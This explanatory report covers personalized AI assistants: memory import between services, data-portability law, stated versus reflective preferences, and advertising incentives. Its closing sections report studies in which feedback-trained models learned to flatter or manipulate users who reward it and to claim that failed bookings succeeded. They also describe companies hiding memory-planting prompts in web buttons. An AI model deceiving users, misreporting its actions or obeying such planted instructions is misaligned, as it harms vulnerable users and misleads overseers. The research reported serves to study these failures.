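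More can be lost when the new assistant imports the memories. In December 2026, Anthropic still called memory imports experimental and said that Claude might not always incorporate them. Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may also drop unrelated personal details. Ines's lesson plans would probably transfer, but Tomás's peanut allergy might not, so she should check for it before asking for lunch ideas.

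Google also lets users bring their old chats to Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). They upload the ZIP file from the other service and can then search and continue the old conversations. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives steps for ChatGPT and Claude, with a limit of 5 GB per file and five files a day. Importing chats keeps details that a list of memories would lose, though Gemini has to draw its own conclusions from them.

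| What Ines has in ChatGPT | Moving to Claude | Moving to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Facts she stated, such as the allergy | In the list, if ChatGPT includes them; Claude may drop personal ones | In the list, if ChatGPT includes them |
| Custom instructions | In the list, or she copies the box | In the list, or she copies the box |
| ChatGPT's inferences about her | Only those that ChatGPT writes down | Only those that ChatGPT writes down |
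| Old chats | Not part of the memory import | Yes, as a ZIP file |
| Connected accounts, such as Gmail | She has to connect them again | She has to connect them again |

Neither company's instructions include an estimate of how much of a memory transfers, so the 70% in the example is a guess. Researchers could measure the actual share by moving a known set of facts from one assistant to another and then asking the second assistant questions that depend on them.

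OpenAI had announced no equivalent tool by the end of March, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI models. The company with the most users has less to gain from imports than its challengers do. People can still move their memories from Claude to ChatGPT by hand. Anthropic tells them to ask Claude to write out its memories word for word, then paste the text into another service.

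Google's tools were initially unavailable in the EU, Switzerland and the UK. They reached the UK on April 29, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026). Google was still promoting them in a November 19 post, *ICYMI* (2026).

### Does the law require portability?

In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which is the ability to take their data out of one service and use it in another. They can get the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, machine-readable format, and can have it sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. The right applies only when the company's legal basis for processing the data is the person's consent or a contract with them. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the EU, so the right should apply there.

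The main uncertainty is what counts as data that a user has provided. In guidance from 2017, EU regulators included both what a person types in and what a service observes, such as a search log or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. They excluded what the company infers from this data, such as a credit score or a profile.

Ines's chats therefore clearly qualify. A saved memory that restates something she said, such as "is vegetarian", probably does too, although the company's software chose the words. A conclusion such as "prefers practical advice to theory" probably doesn't. Based on GPT-4o's ratings of the entries in Dash and colleagues' study, the right would have covered roughly three-quarters of what ChatGPT saved. The share could be lower for a profile that software writes from many chats. Ines can still see the inferences by asking for a copy of her data under the right of access,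 but the company doesn't have to supply them in a form that a rival's software can use.

A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act, is stricter but applies only to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services many businesses depend on to reach customers. Gatekeepers must give users free and continuous access to data that the users provided or generated through their activity. With that access, Ines could link a new assistant to the old one and keep the two synchronized, instead of waiting days for a file. It is debatable whether a memory that software wrote from her chats counts as data "generated" by her activity.

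The EU's Digital Markets Act covers a fixed list of "core platform services", which includes search engines, social networks and virtual assistants but doesn't name generative AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* cites legal scholars who argue that, until the list includes generative AI, some of the law's rules can't address the advantage Gemini gets from Google's other products. The European Commission published its first review of the law, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), on April 28, 2026. The Commission didn't add generative AI to the list, according to Machine Herald's *EU Commission Declares DMA Fit for Purpose in First Statutory Review* (2026).

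ChatGPT might still qualify under an existing category. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that by June, large technology companies were giving the Commission figures on how many people use their assistants. On July 30 the Commission said that a designation for ChatGPT was "possible", according to Bonini (2026) in *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights*. *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company PinMeTo, adds that ChatGPT's reported user numbers were above the law's thresholds. The Commission was still assessing the case at that point.

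The Commission has designated ChatGPT under a different law with a similar name, the Digital Services Act, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains. That law addresses risks from very large services, such as the spread of illegal content, and wouldn't help Ines move her memories.

American law offers less. California's privacy law lets people see the inferences a company has made about them, but its requirement for a machine-readable format applies to information obtained from the consumer, which leaves a gap like the GDPR's. Utah's *Digital Choice Act* (2025) goes further for social media. Since July 1, 2026, it has required social media services to hand over a user's data, including their network of contacts, in a portable form and to let users share data between services. Because its duties are defined around social media, it doesn't appear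 to cover assistants. A separate Utah bill would have made operators of companion chatbots comply with the state's general privacy act. It passed the state House 68 to 1 but never cleared the Senate, according to Ungovr, a site that tracks state laws.

### The Human Context Protocol

Export files and import tools move a copy of the memory, which starts to go out of date as soon as it arrives. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) instead proposes a Human Context Protocol that would keep the memory outside every assistant. It is the report of a March 2026 workshop that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence organized with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services. The consulting firm Slalom is also listed as a backer.

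Under this proposal, Ines would have one memory store that she controls, and assistants would ask it for information. Suppose a new meal-planning assistant wants to suggest lunches:

1. The assistant sends a request to the store, and a permission service checks what Ines has allowed it to see.
2. A component called the context router picks out the permitted memories that the task needs, such as the peanut allergy, and leaves out her job.
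3. The assistant uses these to plan the lunches.
4. A log records what the assistant read and when, so Ines can check it and withdraw permission.
5. If the assistant learns something new, it can add this to the store, where other assistants can use it.

Switching would then mean giving the new assistant permission and taking it away from the old one. In the report's example, a pupil named Alice changes to a different maths app. The new app gets her level in each topic and the mistakes she tends to make, so it starts at the right place on the first day.

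The report also proposes that the store separate facts users have stated from conclusions a model has drawn, and let users see and correct the conclusions. This would help Ines more than the GDPR's portability right, but only if assistants share what they infer. An assistant could read from the common store without adding its most useful conclusions to it, which would leave her locked in much as before.

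Earlier projects with similar aims struggled. Personal data stores called "pods" gave users fine-grained control over permissions, but they were a chore to run and few apps supported them. Stanford HAI argues that language models make the idea more practical, because people can now state permissions in ordinary language and software can read memories written as plain text. This saves users some effort but doesn't give companies a reason to take part. The report acknowledges that the firms best placed to build detailed memories also benefit most from keeping them non-portable. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft aren't among the named backers, and the report treats open standards and real-world pilots as work still to do.

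### Would a portable profile be safer?

A single store of facts about someone's health, money, work and relationships is a richer target than the same facts scattered over several services. A thief who got into it, or tricked Ines into granting too much access, would get everything at once. A false memory in a shared store would also reach every assistant that reads it, whereas a false memory in ChatGPT now stays there.

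The proposal addresses this by never giving any assistant the whole profile. That approach depends on the router picking only what each task needs, which leading models often failed to do in the CIMemories tests. Strict permissions by category would help, though a landlord and a doctor may both need something from the same category.

An essay in Observer proposes going further by storing the memories in an encrypted vault and logging each permission on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. A reliable log would show Ines that a company had read about her son's allergy, but it couldn't show that the company had deleted its copy afterwards.

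Current import tools make a profile easier to steal. Anyone who picks up a user's unlocked tablet can paste the export prompt into the assistant and get a list of what it remembers. Kanchwala reports that some people's lists included details they had forgotten sharing, such as astrological information.

Portability may also help large companies collect more data. Google saves imported chats with the user's other Gemini activity and uses that activity to improve its services, including by training AI models. Someone who moves three years of ChatGPT conversations to Gemini gives Google those conversations in an afternoon, including whatever they said about people like Rui. Smaller companies could benefit from imports too, but people are more likely to move to a service they have heard of.

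This is a good argument for limiting what the receiving company may do with imported data. It is a weaker argument against portability itself, since without portability the data stays with another large company. The EU's Data Act is a precedent for such limits. It lets people share data from connected devices with other companies but bars gatekeepers from receiving it this way. A milder rule would let Google use imported chats to answer Ines, but to train its models only if she separately agreed.

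### Do people actually switch?

The evidence is thin. Android Authority wrote in March 2026 that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memories and chat history, but gave no data. Sanglaji, who manages the Gemini app at Google, wrote that starting over "can feel daunting". She was promoting a tool that solves this problem, though Google presumably built it because it thought memory was keeping people away.

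Some people have left ChatGPT anyway. Kanchwala reported that users were moving to Claude that same month to support Anthropic's stance in a dispute with the US government. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions Claude's coding ability and unhappiness with OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense as possible reasons for switching. Neither article reports how many people moved or whether they used the import tool. Memory doesn't stop everyone from switching, but the people who left may have been those with the least to lose by doing so.

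A useful study would compare how often people leave an assistant with memory on and with it off. A company would have to assign the setting at random, because users who choose to turn memory off may already be less committed. Outsiders might have learned something by comparing the UK with the United States, where Gemini's import tools arrived a month earlier, if Google had not introduced memory for UK users on the same day as the tools. A rise in the number of people moving to Gemini in the UK could have come from either change.

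## Which of a person's preferences should an assistant learn?

If Ines does switch, her new assistant will have to learn what she likes from what she tells it and how she reacts to its answers, and the two can conflict.

Suppose a user is writing an article for a teachers' magazine and puts "Be blunt about my drafts" in her custom instructions. Over two weeks she asks for comments ten times. Six of the replies mostly praise her, and four are blunt, including one that tells her to cut the first two pages. She gives a thumbs-up to five of the flattering replies and one of the blunt ones, and she tends to keep chatting after praise. A month later she rereads all ten and is glad only of the blunt ones, because they made the article better.

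Ines's case involves three kinds of preference. Stated preferences are what a person says they want. Revealed preferences are what their choices, ratings and time spent suggest they want. Reflective preferences are what they would endorse wanting after informed thought. Nobody can observe reflective preferences directly, but Ines's judgment a month later is some evidence of them.

| Signal | What Ines did | What an assistant would learn |
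|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Asked for bluntness | Criticize her drafts |
| Ratings | Approved 5 of 6 flattering replies and 1 of 4 blunt ones | Praise her drafts |
| Time spent | Chatted for longer after praise | Praise her drafts and invite her to continue |
| Later judgment | Was glad of all 4 blunt replies and none of the others | Criticize her drafts |

All of these signals have flaws. The instruction leaves unclear how blunt to be and whether she also wants bluntness about a condolence letter. The later judgment may be hindsight, since she might have blamed the criticism if the magazine had rejected the article.

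Ratings depend on who gives them and why. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three large sets of ratings. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, that gap was 23.4 points on a public voting site, while in a study designed to capture diverse values the preferred answer was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

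The same conflict arises outside writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that adapts to this behavior will give the answers, but one that adapts to the goal of learning will give hints.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper gives the best-known account of how people can disagree with their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

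Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One wants to be free of his craving but can't resist it, so he takes the drug against his own will. The other has never considered which of his desires he would like to act on. Frankfurt calls the second addict a "wanton", a category that also includes animals and young children.

Ines enjoys praise, but she doesn't want that enjoyment to decide what happens to her drafts. Her thumbs-ups express the first-order desire, while her instruction expresses something like a second-order volition. A system that learns only from her ratings therefore treats her as a wanton. Enjoying a compliment is much less serious than addiction, but the conflict has the same structure.

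### When more time means less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a similar conflict mathematically. Their model is about feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a chat if each item is one exchange with the assistant. They divide the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and use four quantities:

- v is the average value of an exchange to the thoughtful self, as long as she still has something to gain from the session.
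- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each exchange, that she still has something to gain.
- p is the probability that an exchange tempts the impulsive self into another one, whether or not it is worth having. The researchers call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

The useful part of a session lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, and she gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for an average of p/(1 − p) more exchanges, and she loses W each time. This gives:

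time spent = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The thoughtful self decides whether to start a session. If she expects its value to be negative, she doesn't start it, and both results are zero.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that Ines has about five useful exchanges in a session. The company then makes the replies harder to leave, perhaps by ending each one with a compliment and an offer to look at another paragraph. This raises p and changes nothing else:

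| Moreishness (p) | Exchanges per session | Value to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.75, she spends 60% more time with the assistant and gets 60% less out of it, but the company sees only the time. If the company had instead kept p at 0 and made the assistant useful for longer, with q at 0.875, the average session would also last eight exchanges, but its value to her would be 8. The company can't tell from session length which of these has happened. If it keeps raising p, its figures improve until she abruptly quits.

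The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it treats time spent as a measure of happiness.

Encouragement can still be worthwhile in this model. Suppose it raises p to 0.5 but also keeps Ines writing, so that each useful exchange is worth 2.5 instead of 2. A session is then worth 1.5 × 5 − 1 = 6.5, more than she got without encouragement.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users about their satisfaction and checking whether it rises or falls as sessions get longer. A company could also ask how long people meant to stay. In the example, Ines meant to have five exchanges and had eight, so three were unwanted. But companies get far less data from surveys than from watching what people do, which is one reason they rely on behavior.

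### When the assistant changes what someone wants

In that model, the thoughtful self always wants the same things, but a real assistant may change what people want. After six months of praise, Ines may come to expect it and find criticism rude, while after six months of criticism, she may get used to that and value it. Either way, she could sincerely say at the end that she is happy, so we can't tell from her later satisfaction which assistant served her better.

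There is some evidence that people's preferences adapt to the AI they use. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually found the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They seem to have got used to whichever kind they had. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants chose immediately after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted.

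Many methods of training AI on human feedback treat preferences as a fixed target. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead include them among the things that a system changes:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, b is their beliefs, a is the AI's action, and m is how the product presents it. The primes mark the next moment. So what Ines wants tomorrow (θ′) depends partly on what the assistant does today (a).

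Kanwal and Tran propose several conditions that a system must meet, including one they call reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

τ is everything that happened over the period, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and D measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back. The system may act only in ways that keep this dissatisfaction below a limit, ε. On its own, this condition has an obvious loophole, because the assistant helps to determine θ_T. Six months of praise would pass if it taught Ines to like praise. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. They call their model a sketch, and a developer would still have to find a way to measure D and choose ε.

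*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why some changes in preference are harder to judge than others. If Ines learns that editors usually cut long introductions and then wants harsher comments on hers, she has the same goal as before and better information. An assistant could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. But people's preferences can also drift, or change because they deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to an environment that may be addictive or oppressive. The new preferences then aren't better informed than the old ones, so the assistant can't choose between them by asking what the person would want with more information.

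Serving whatever the person wants now gives the system a reason to steer them towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Averaging over past, present and future preferences requires someone to decide how much each counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it means to serve a person whose preferences the AI can influence. Each one either permits influence the person wouldn't want or is too cautious.

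As Kanwal and Tran explain, one of the cautious definitions allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Ines might now consider empty praise worse than no reply, but if she came to love praise, she might consider criticism worse than no reply. The assistant would then have to say nothing about her drafts.

### Four ways to learn what people would endorse

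The simplest proposal is to ask people about their goals. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide the user through a dialogue about their values, then uses the answers to steer an AI system. It draws on consumer research in which people who had to think about trade-offs gave more stable accounts of what they wanted. An assistant might usefully ask Ines whether she would rather finish the article sooner or have it critiqued thoroughly first.

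The wording of the questions matters, because people often form preferences while answering. In an experiment Kanwal and Tran cite, people favored a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Ines might likewise choose "honest" comments over "flattering" ones, but "supportive" comments over "harsh" ones.

Kelley and Riedl wrote a scoring guide for testing whether an assistant sticks to a stated goal. An invented user has an immediate preference that conflicts with their long-term goal. After each round, a judge model checks whether the assistant has drifted from the goal towards the preference.

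Another proposal is to collect ratings after people have acted on an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for ratings just after a chat about something like shopping, travel or homework. When the user later opens a related email in Gmail, the extension shows the old answer and asks again. Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair.

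Trust ratings changed in 40 of the pairs, and 32 of those changes were downward. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it was no longer in force. The drop in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant change among the five qualities tested, so it could be due to chance. People may also have become more critical because the extension kept asking them to reconsider. One said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how affirming the answers were. The researchers didn't train a model on the delayed ratings, so the study shows only that such ratings can be collected and sometimes differ from the initial ones.

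*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by showing people a simulation of what would happen next before they rate an answer. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way gave more useful advice than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. This is the most encouraging result of the four approaches, but the ratings depend on the simulation being accurate. It would be fairly easy to simulate whether a recommended product has the feature a customer needs, and much harder to simulate how an editor would respond to Ines's article. According to the paper, complex situations with many stages will need better simulations.

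People could also give instructions that bind their later selves. Ines's custom instruction does this weakly, since she can delete it whenever a comment stings. A stronger version might make her wait a day before a change takes effect. The wait would help if she had a moment of weakness but annoy her if she had changed her mind, and the assistant couldn't easily tell which had happened. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss break reminders in feeds, which people can use in a similar way. Their model predicts that breaks help most when content is very moreish and may do little otherwise.

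Before any of this can work, assistants have to follow standing instructions reliably, which ChatGPT still didn't do in OpenAI's June 2026 tests.

The remaining proposal is to limit how far a system may change people. The main example comes from recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method with three steps:

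1. Learn from data on users' behavior how their preferences change under different recommendations.
2. Define "safe" shifts, for example by comparing users' preferences with those they started with, or with those they would develop if the system recommended items at random.
3. Train the recommender with a penalty for moving users away from the safe shifts.

In simulations, systems trained with the penalty stayed much closer to the safe shifts than systems trained without it. The researchers could check the results because the simulated users had known preferences, but real people's preferences can't be checked this way.

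It is also unclear what an assistant should be compared with, because nobody wants random comments on a draft. A version without memory might work, although it could still influence people. If the comparison is instead with the user's starting preferences, a strict penalty would discourage changes that she would welcome. Ines, for example, might want an assistant to help her learn to like criticism of her writing.

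### Who decides what someone would want on reflection?

A serious objection to serving reflective preferences is that it invites paternalism. Someone has to decide what Ines would want after informed thought, and that person may not be Ines. If she complains that the assistant is too harsh, a system designed to serve her thoughtful self could dismiss the complaint as coming from her impulsive self. Nothing she said would then count against the system. A company could defend almost any design this way, including one that mainly benefits the company.

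The thoughtful self isn't always right, either. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that its preferences are the person's "actual" ones. An exercise in the Pomona College notes is to think of someone who would be freer if they acted on a desire they wish they didn't have. One example is a man who has learned to be ashamed of his attraction to other men. He may sincerely wish it away, but an assistant that helped him suppress it would harm him by serving his second-order desire. On a much smaller scale, Ines may want blunt criticism only because a teacher once told her that real writers can take it, even though encouragement keeps her writing.

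The notes also raise the question of why anyone should stop at second-order desires, since a person can have desires about those too. The philosopher Scanlon points out that Frankfurt later turned to the related question of which higher-order wants a person identifies with wholeheartedly. Neither a record of ratings nor a developer can answer that question for Ines.

But a company that trains its assistant on thumbs-ups has also decided which of Ines's preferences count, and that assistant may change her just as much. The paternalism objection is much weaker when an assistant relies on her own considered judgments. An assistant that stays blunt despite her ratings because she asked for bluntness is following one of her judgments over another, while one that withholds praise because its developer thinks praise is bad for people is following the developer's judgment.

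How much an assistant may hold back also depends on its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles, which society would have to agree on, instead of simply matching a user's preferences. People expect a teacher to hold back answers, as the chatbot in the Taipei Python course did, but a general assistant that did this to an adult who just needs a formula would be insulting. For the learner who keeps asking for direct answers, a general assistant should probably give the answer and offer hints, unless the learner has asked it to hold back.

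Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a good general assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values, avoid assuming that a preference in one part of their life applies to another, and leave hard choices to them. It would give the person's values priority over a passing request, but let those values change. This is sensible, though it leaves open how the assistant should tell a value from a passing request.

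After a few weeks, the assistant could tell Ines that she had asked for blunt comments but rated the gentler ones higher, and ask which she wanted. She might answer that she wants bluntness about structure and kindness about her sentences, which the assistant could not have learned from her instruction or her ratings.

Many users will never write an instruction or answer a question about what they want, so the assistant can learn their preferences only from their behavior. A cautious default would let these users' ratings influence the tone of a comment but not its content. If a user dislikes harsh comments, the assistant would still say that the first two pages of a draft should be cut, but more gently.

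## Whose interests does a personalized assistant serve?

Ines's instructions conflicted with her ratings, but both came from her. Other people and companies also gain or lose from what an assistant tells its user, and some of them pay for the assistant or own it.

Suppose Daniel's assistant has a record of his depression, and late one night he types, "I can't sleep. What should I buy?"

| Who has a stake | What they would want from the answer | What the record of his depression is worth to them |
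|---|---|---|
| Daniel tonight | Something that gets him to sleep | A suggestion that suits his condition |
| Daniel in three months | Advice that deals with the cause | The link between his mood and his sleep |
| The company that runs the assistant | A satisfied user who comes back, subscribes or sees an ad | A reason for him to stay, and a clue to what he might buy |
| A seller of sleep supplements | A sale | A sign that he is a likely customer |
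| His employer, if he asks on a work account | A rested employee, and no liability for bad advice | Information he would rather it didn't have |
| Society | Sound health advice for everyone who asks | Very little |

Suppose a man who can't sleep asks an assistant what to buy, and the assistant has a record of his depression. A good answer might be that he probably doesn't need to buy anything, and that he should get out of bed until he feels sleepy and tell his doctor, because sleep problems often accompany depression. This advice would leave him better off in three months, but he may give it a thumbs-down tonight because he asked what to buy. It also earns nothing for companies that sell sleep products. The record of his depression makes this answer possible, but it also makes him worth advertising to.

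An employer that pays for an assistant also chooses its settings, which can leave employees unable to see or delete what it has stored about them. A shop that puts an assistant on its website wants to sell its own products, though customers may take the assistant's suggestions as neutral.

### How the companies make money

A subscription brings in the same amount however much Daniel uses the assistant, while every answer costs the company something to compute. Ads bring in money along with the answers. For one user in one month:

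profit = s + n × (a − c)

Suppose each answer costs the company one cent to compute. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, the company keeps $17 after computing costs if he gets 300 answers and $11 if he gets 900. If a free user's answers each bring in an average of 1.5 cents of advertising, the company keeps $1.50 at 300 answers and $4.50 at 900. These numbers are invented, but whenever the average advertising income per answer is higher than the computing cost, the company earns more the longer people chat.

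Subscriptions therefore remove the seller's interest from Daniel's case, but not the conflict between his interests tonight and those three months from now. People renew what they enjoy, and someone attached to an assistant is unlikely to cancel.

ChatGPT earns money from both subscriptions and ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads began in the United States on February 9, 2026, and had reached the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11. They appear for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. CJR reported that the ad pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools.

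As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company picks ads using the current conversation and, if ad personalization is on, past chats, memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, never chats or memories. Users can turn off the use of past chats and memory, or all ad personalization, but they still see ads based on the current chat. Personalized ads weren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

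Meta makes its money from ads on Facebook and Instagram, so its assistant can pay for itself without showing ads itself. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts, videos and ads they see on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. Meta says users can adjust what they see through its ad settings, but TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that they can't opt out of this use of their chats.

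| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Below answers, and during image generation in a test | On Meta's other services, such as Facebook and Instagram |
| Rule for sensitive topics | No ads next to chats about personal health, mental health or politics | No ads based on chats about health, politics, religion, sexual orientation and some other topics |
| What the rule leaves open | Whether a memory about health can influence an ad next to a different chat | Whether a chat about health can influence the posts and videos people see |

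Under OpenAI's rule, Daniel should see no ad below his question about sleep, provided the software classifies it as a health question. The rule covers where ads appear, not which memories help choose them, so it leaves open whether his depression could influence an ad next to a recipe the following day. Meta's rule prohibits that influence on ads, but its announcement doesn't extend the prohibition to other content. Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp affect a person's other accounts only if the person has linked them.

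OpenAI has already changed how it describes its ads. In February it said it would show the most relevant ad first if several advertisers matched a chat, but by October it was also considering how much each advertiser bid. It had also ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health" in February. By October it was letting some health and finance advertisers take part, and the ban referred to "personal health" instead. These are ordinary steps for a growing advertising business, but users who read the February rules may not know about them.

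OpenAI also promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which come from a separate system. Outsiders could test this by comparing answers from accounts with and without ads. The answers can still influence the ads, because ads can draw on the current chat, which includes answers shaped by memory. If ChatGPT mentions Tomás's allergy while suggesting snacks, an ad for nut-free biscuits could follow. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Outsiders can't easily check that, because it depends on what the company measures when it trains and tests its models.

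ChatGPT and Microsoft's new Copilot app may use memories to choose ads, whereas Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

Some sellers have tried to get into assistants' memories without paying. In February 2026, CJR reports, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, telling the user's assistant to remember them as trusted sources or recommend their products first. The researchers found more than fifty such prompts from 31 companies. A memory planted this way could influence Daniel's answer directly, with no ad label.

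### When a model learns who will reward it

Companies have reasons to train models on users' ratings, which cost nothing and reflect what customers like. When paid annotators rate answers, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators in general. In a conversation with a user, however, the context window may include a great deal about the person who will do the rating.

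In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns the highest reward. The reward came from simulated users, played by another model, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

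In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Some users, described with traits such as being gullible or overdependent on the therapist, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

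Suppose that users give +1 to an answer they like and −1 to one they dislike, and that 2% of users like harmful encouragement and dislike sound advice, while the rest have the opposite preference. Giving everyone sound advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement scores −0.96. Giving encouragement only to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else scores 1, the highest possible average. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone sound advice, but a model can get it whenever the text reveals which kind of user it is dealing with. A saved memory such as "trusts the assistant completely" would be enough.

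The other settings produced different kinds of manipulation. A booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and instead nudged people away from booking, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the changes, presumably because they didn't include the cues that triggered the behavior.

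These results are old and come from small models and simulated users, and the researchers call one of the four settings unrealistic. Similar behavior emerged in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's assistant manipulates users this way.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't tell which users want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be empathetic, using a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward, and varied only the share of simulated users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum Jain and colleagues had used. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them.

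Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the people at fault. After training, this rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users seeking validation, and it didn't rise when there were no such users. The model was still as good at distinguishing people at fault from those who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave people no measurable protection. The rate of siding with people at fault rose by 11 points when they asked and by 13 points when they made no request.

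When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result was closer to what Williams and colleagues had found. The model sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other users who were at fault less often than before training.

If this holds for real products, a model without information about its users would learn to flatter everyone a little, while one with memory could learn to flatter only the people who reward flattery and be frank with the rest. Ines might prefer the second model, since it could be frank with her. But the users who get the flattery may be those it harms most, and a company that looked only at average behavior would notice less of it. The experiment used one small model and simulated users, and it's unclear whether a memory that only hints at someone's goal would have the same effect as stating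 the goal directly.

### What real ratings reward

Companies that have trained models on users' real reactions have run into cruder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper, describes a model that learned to overuse "bye, sending love!" because users had often given messages like that a heart. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of its answers before training and in 2.8% after the most aggressive version of the training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, describes how people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs learns to favor pleasantries. The developers decided that such signals were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly and used them only to help rank candidate answers. Rewards based on the same kind of signal had contributed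 to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

Ratings can also reward more serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases where the assistant might lead people to false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or script personal decisions, such as what to text an ex-partner. The most common severe type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

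In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that someone had already acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgments, often because the person expressed regret. Ratings were above average when the conversation showed that someone had adopted a false belief, presumably because the person still believed it.

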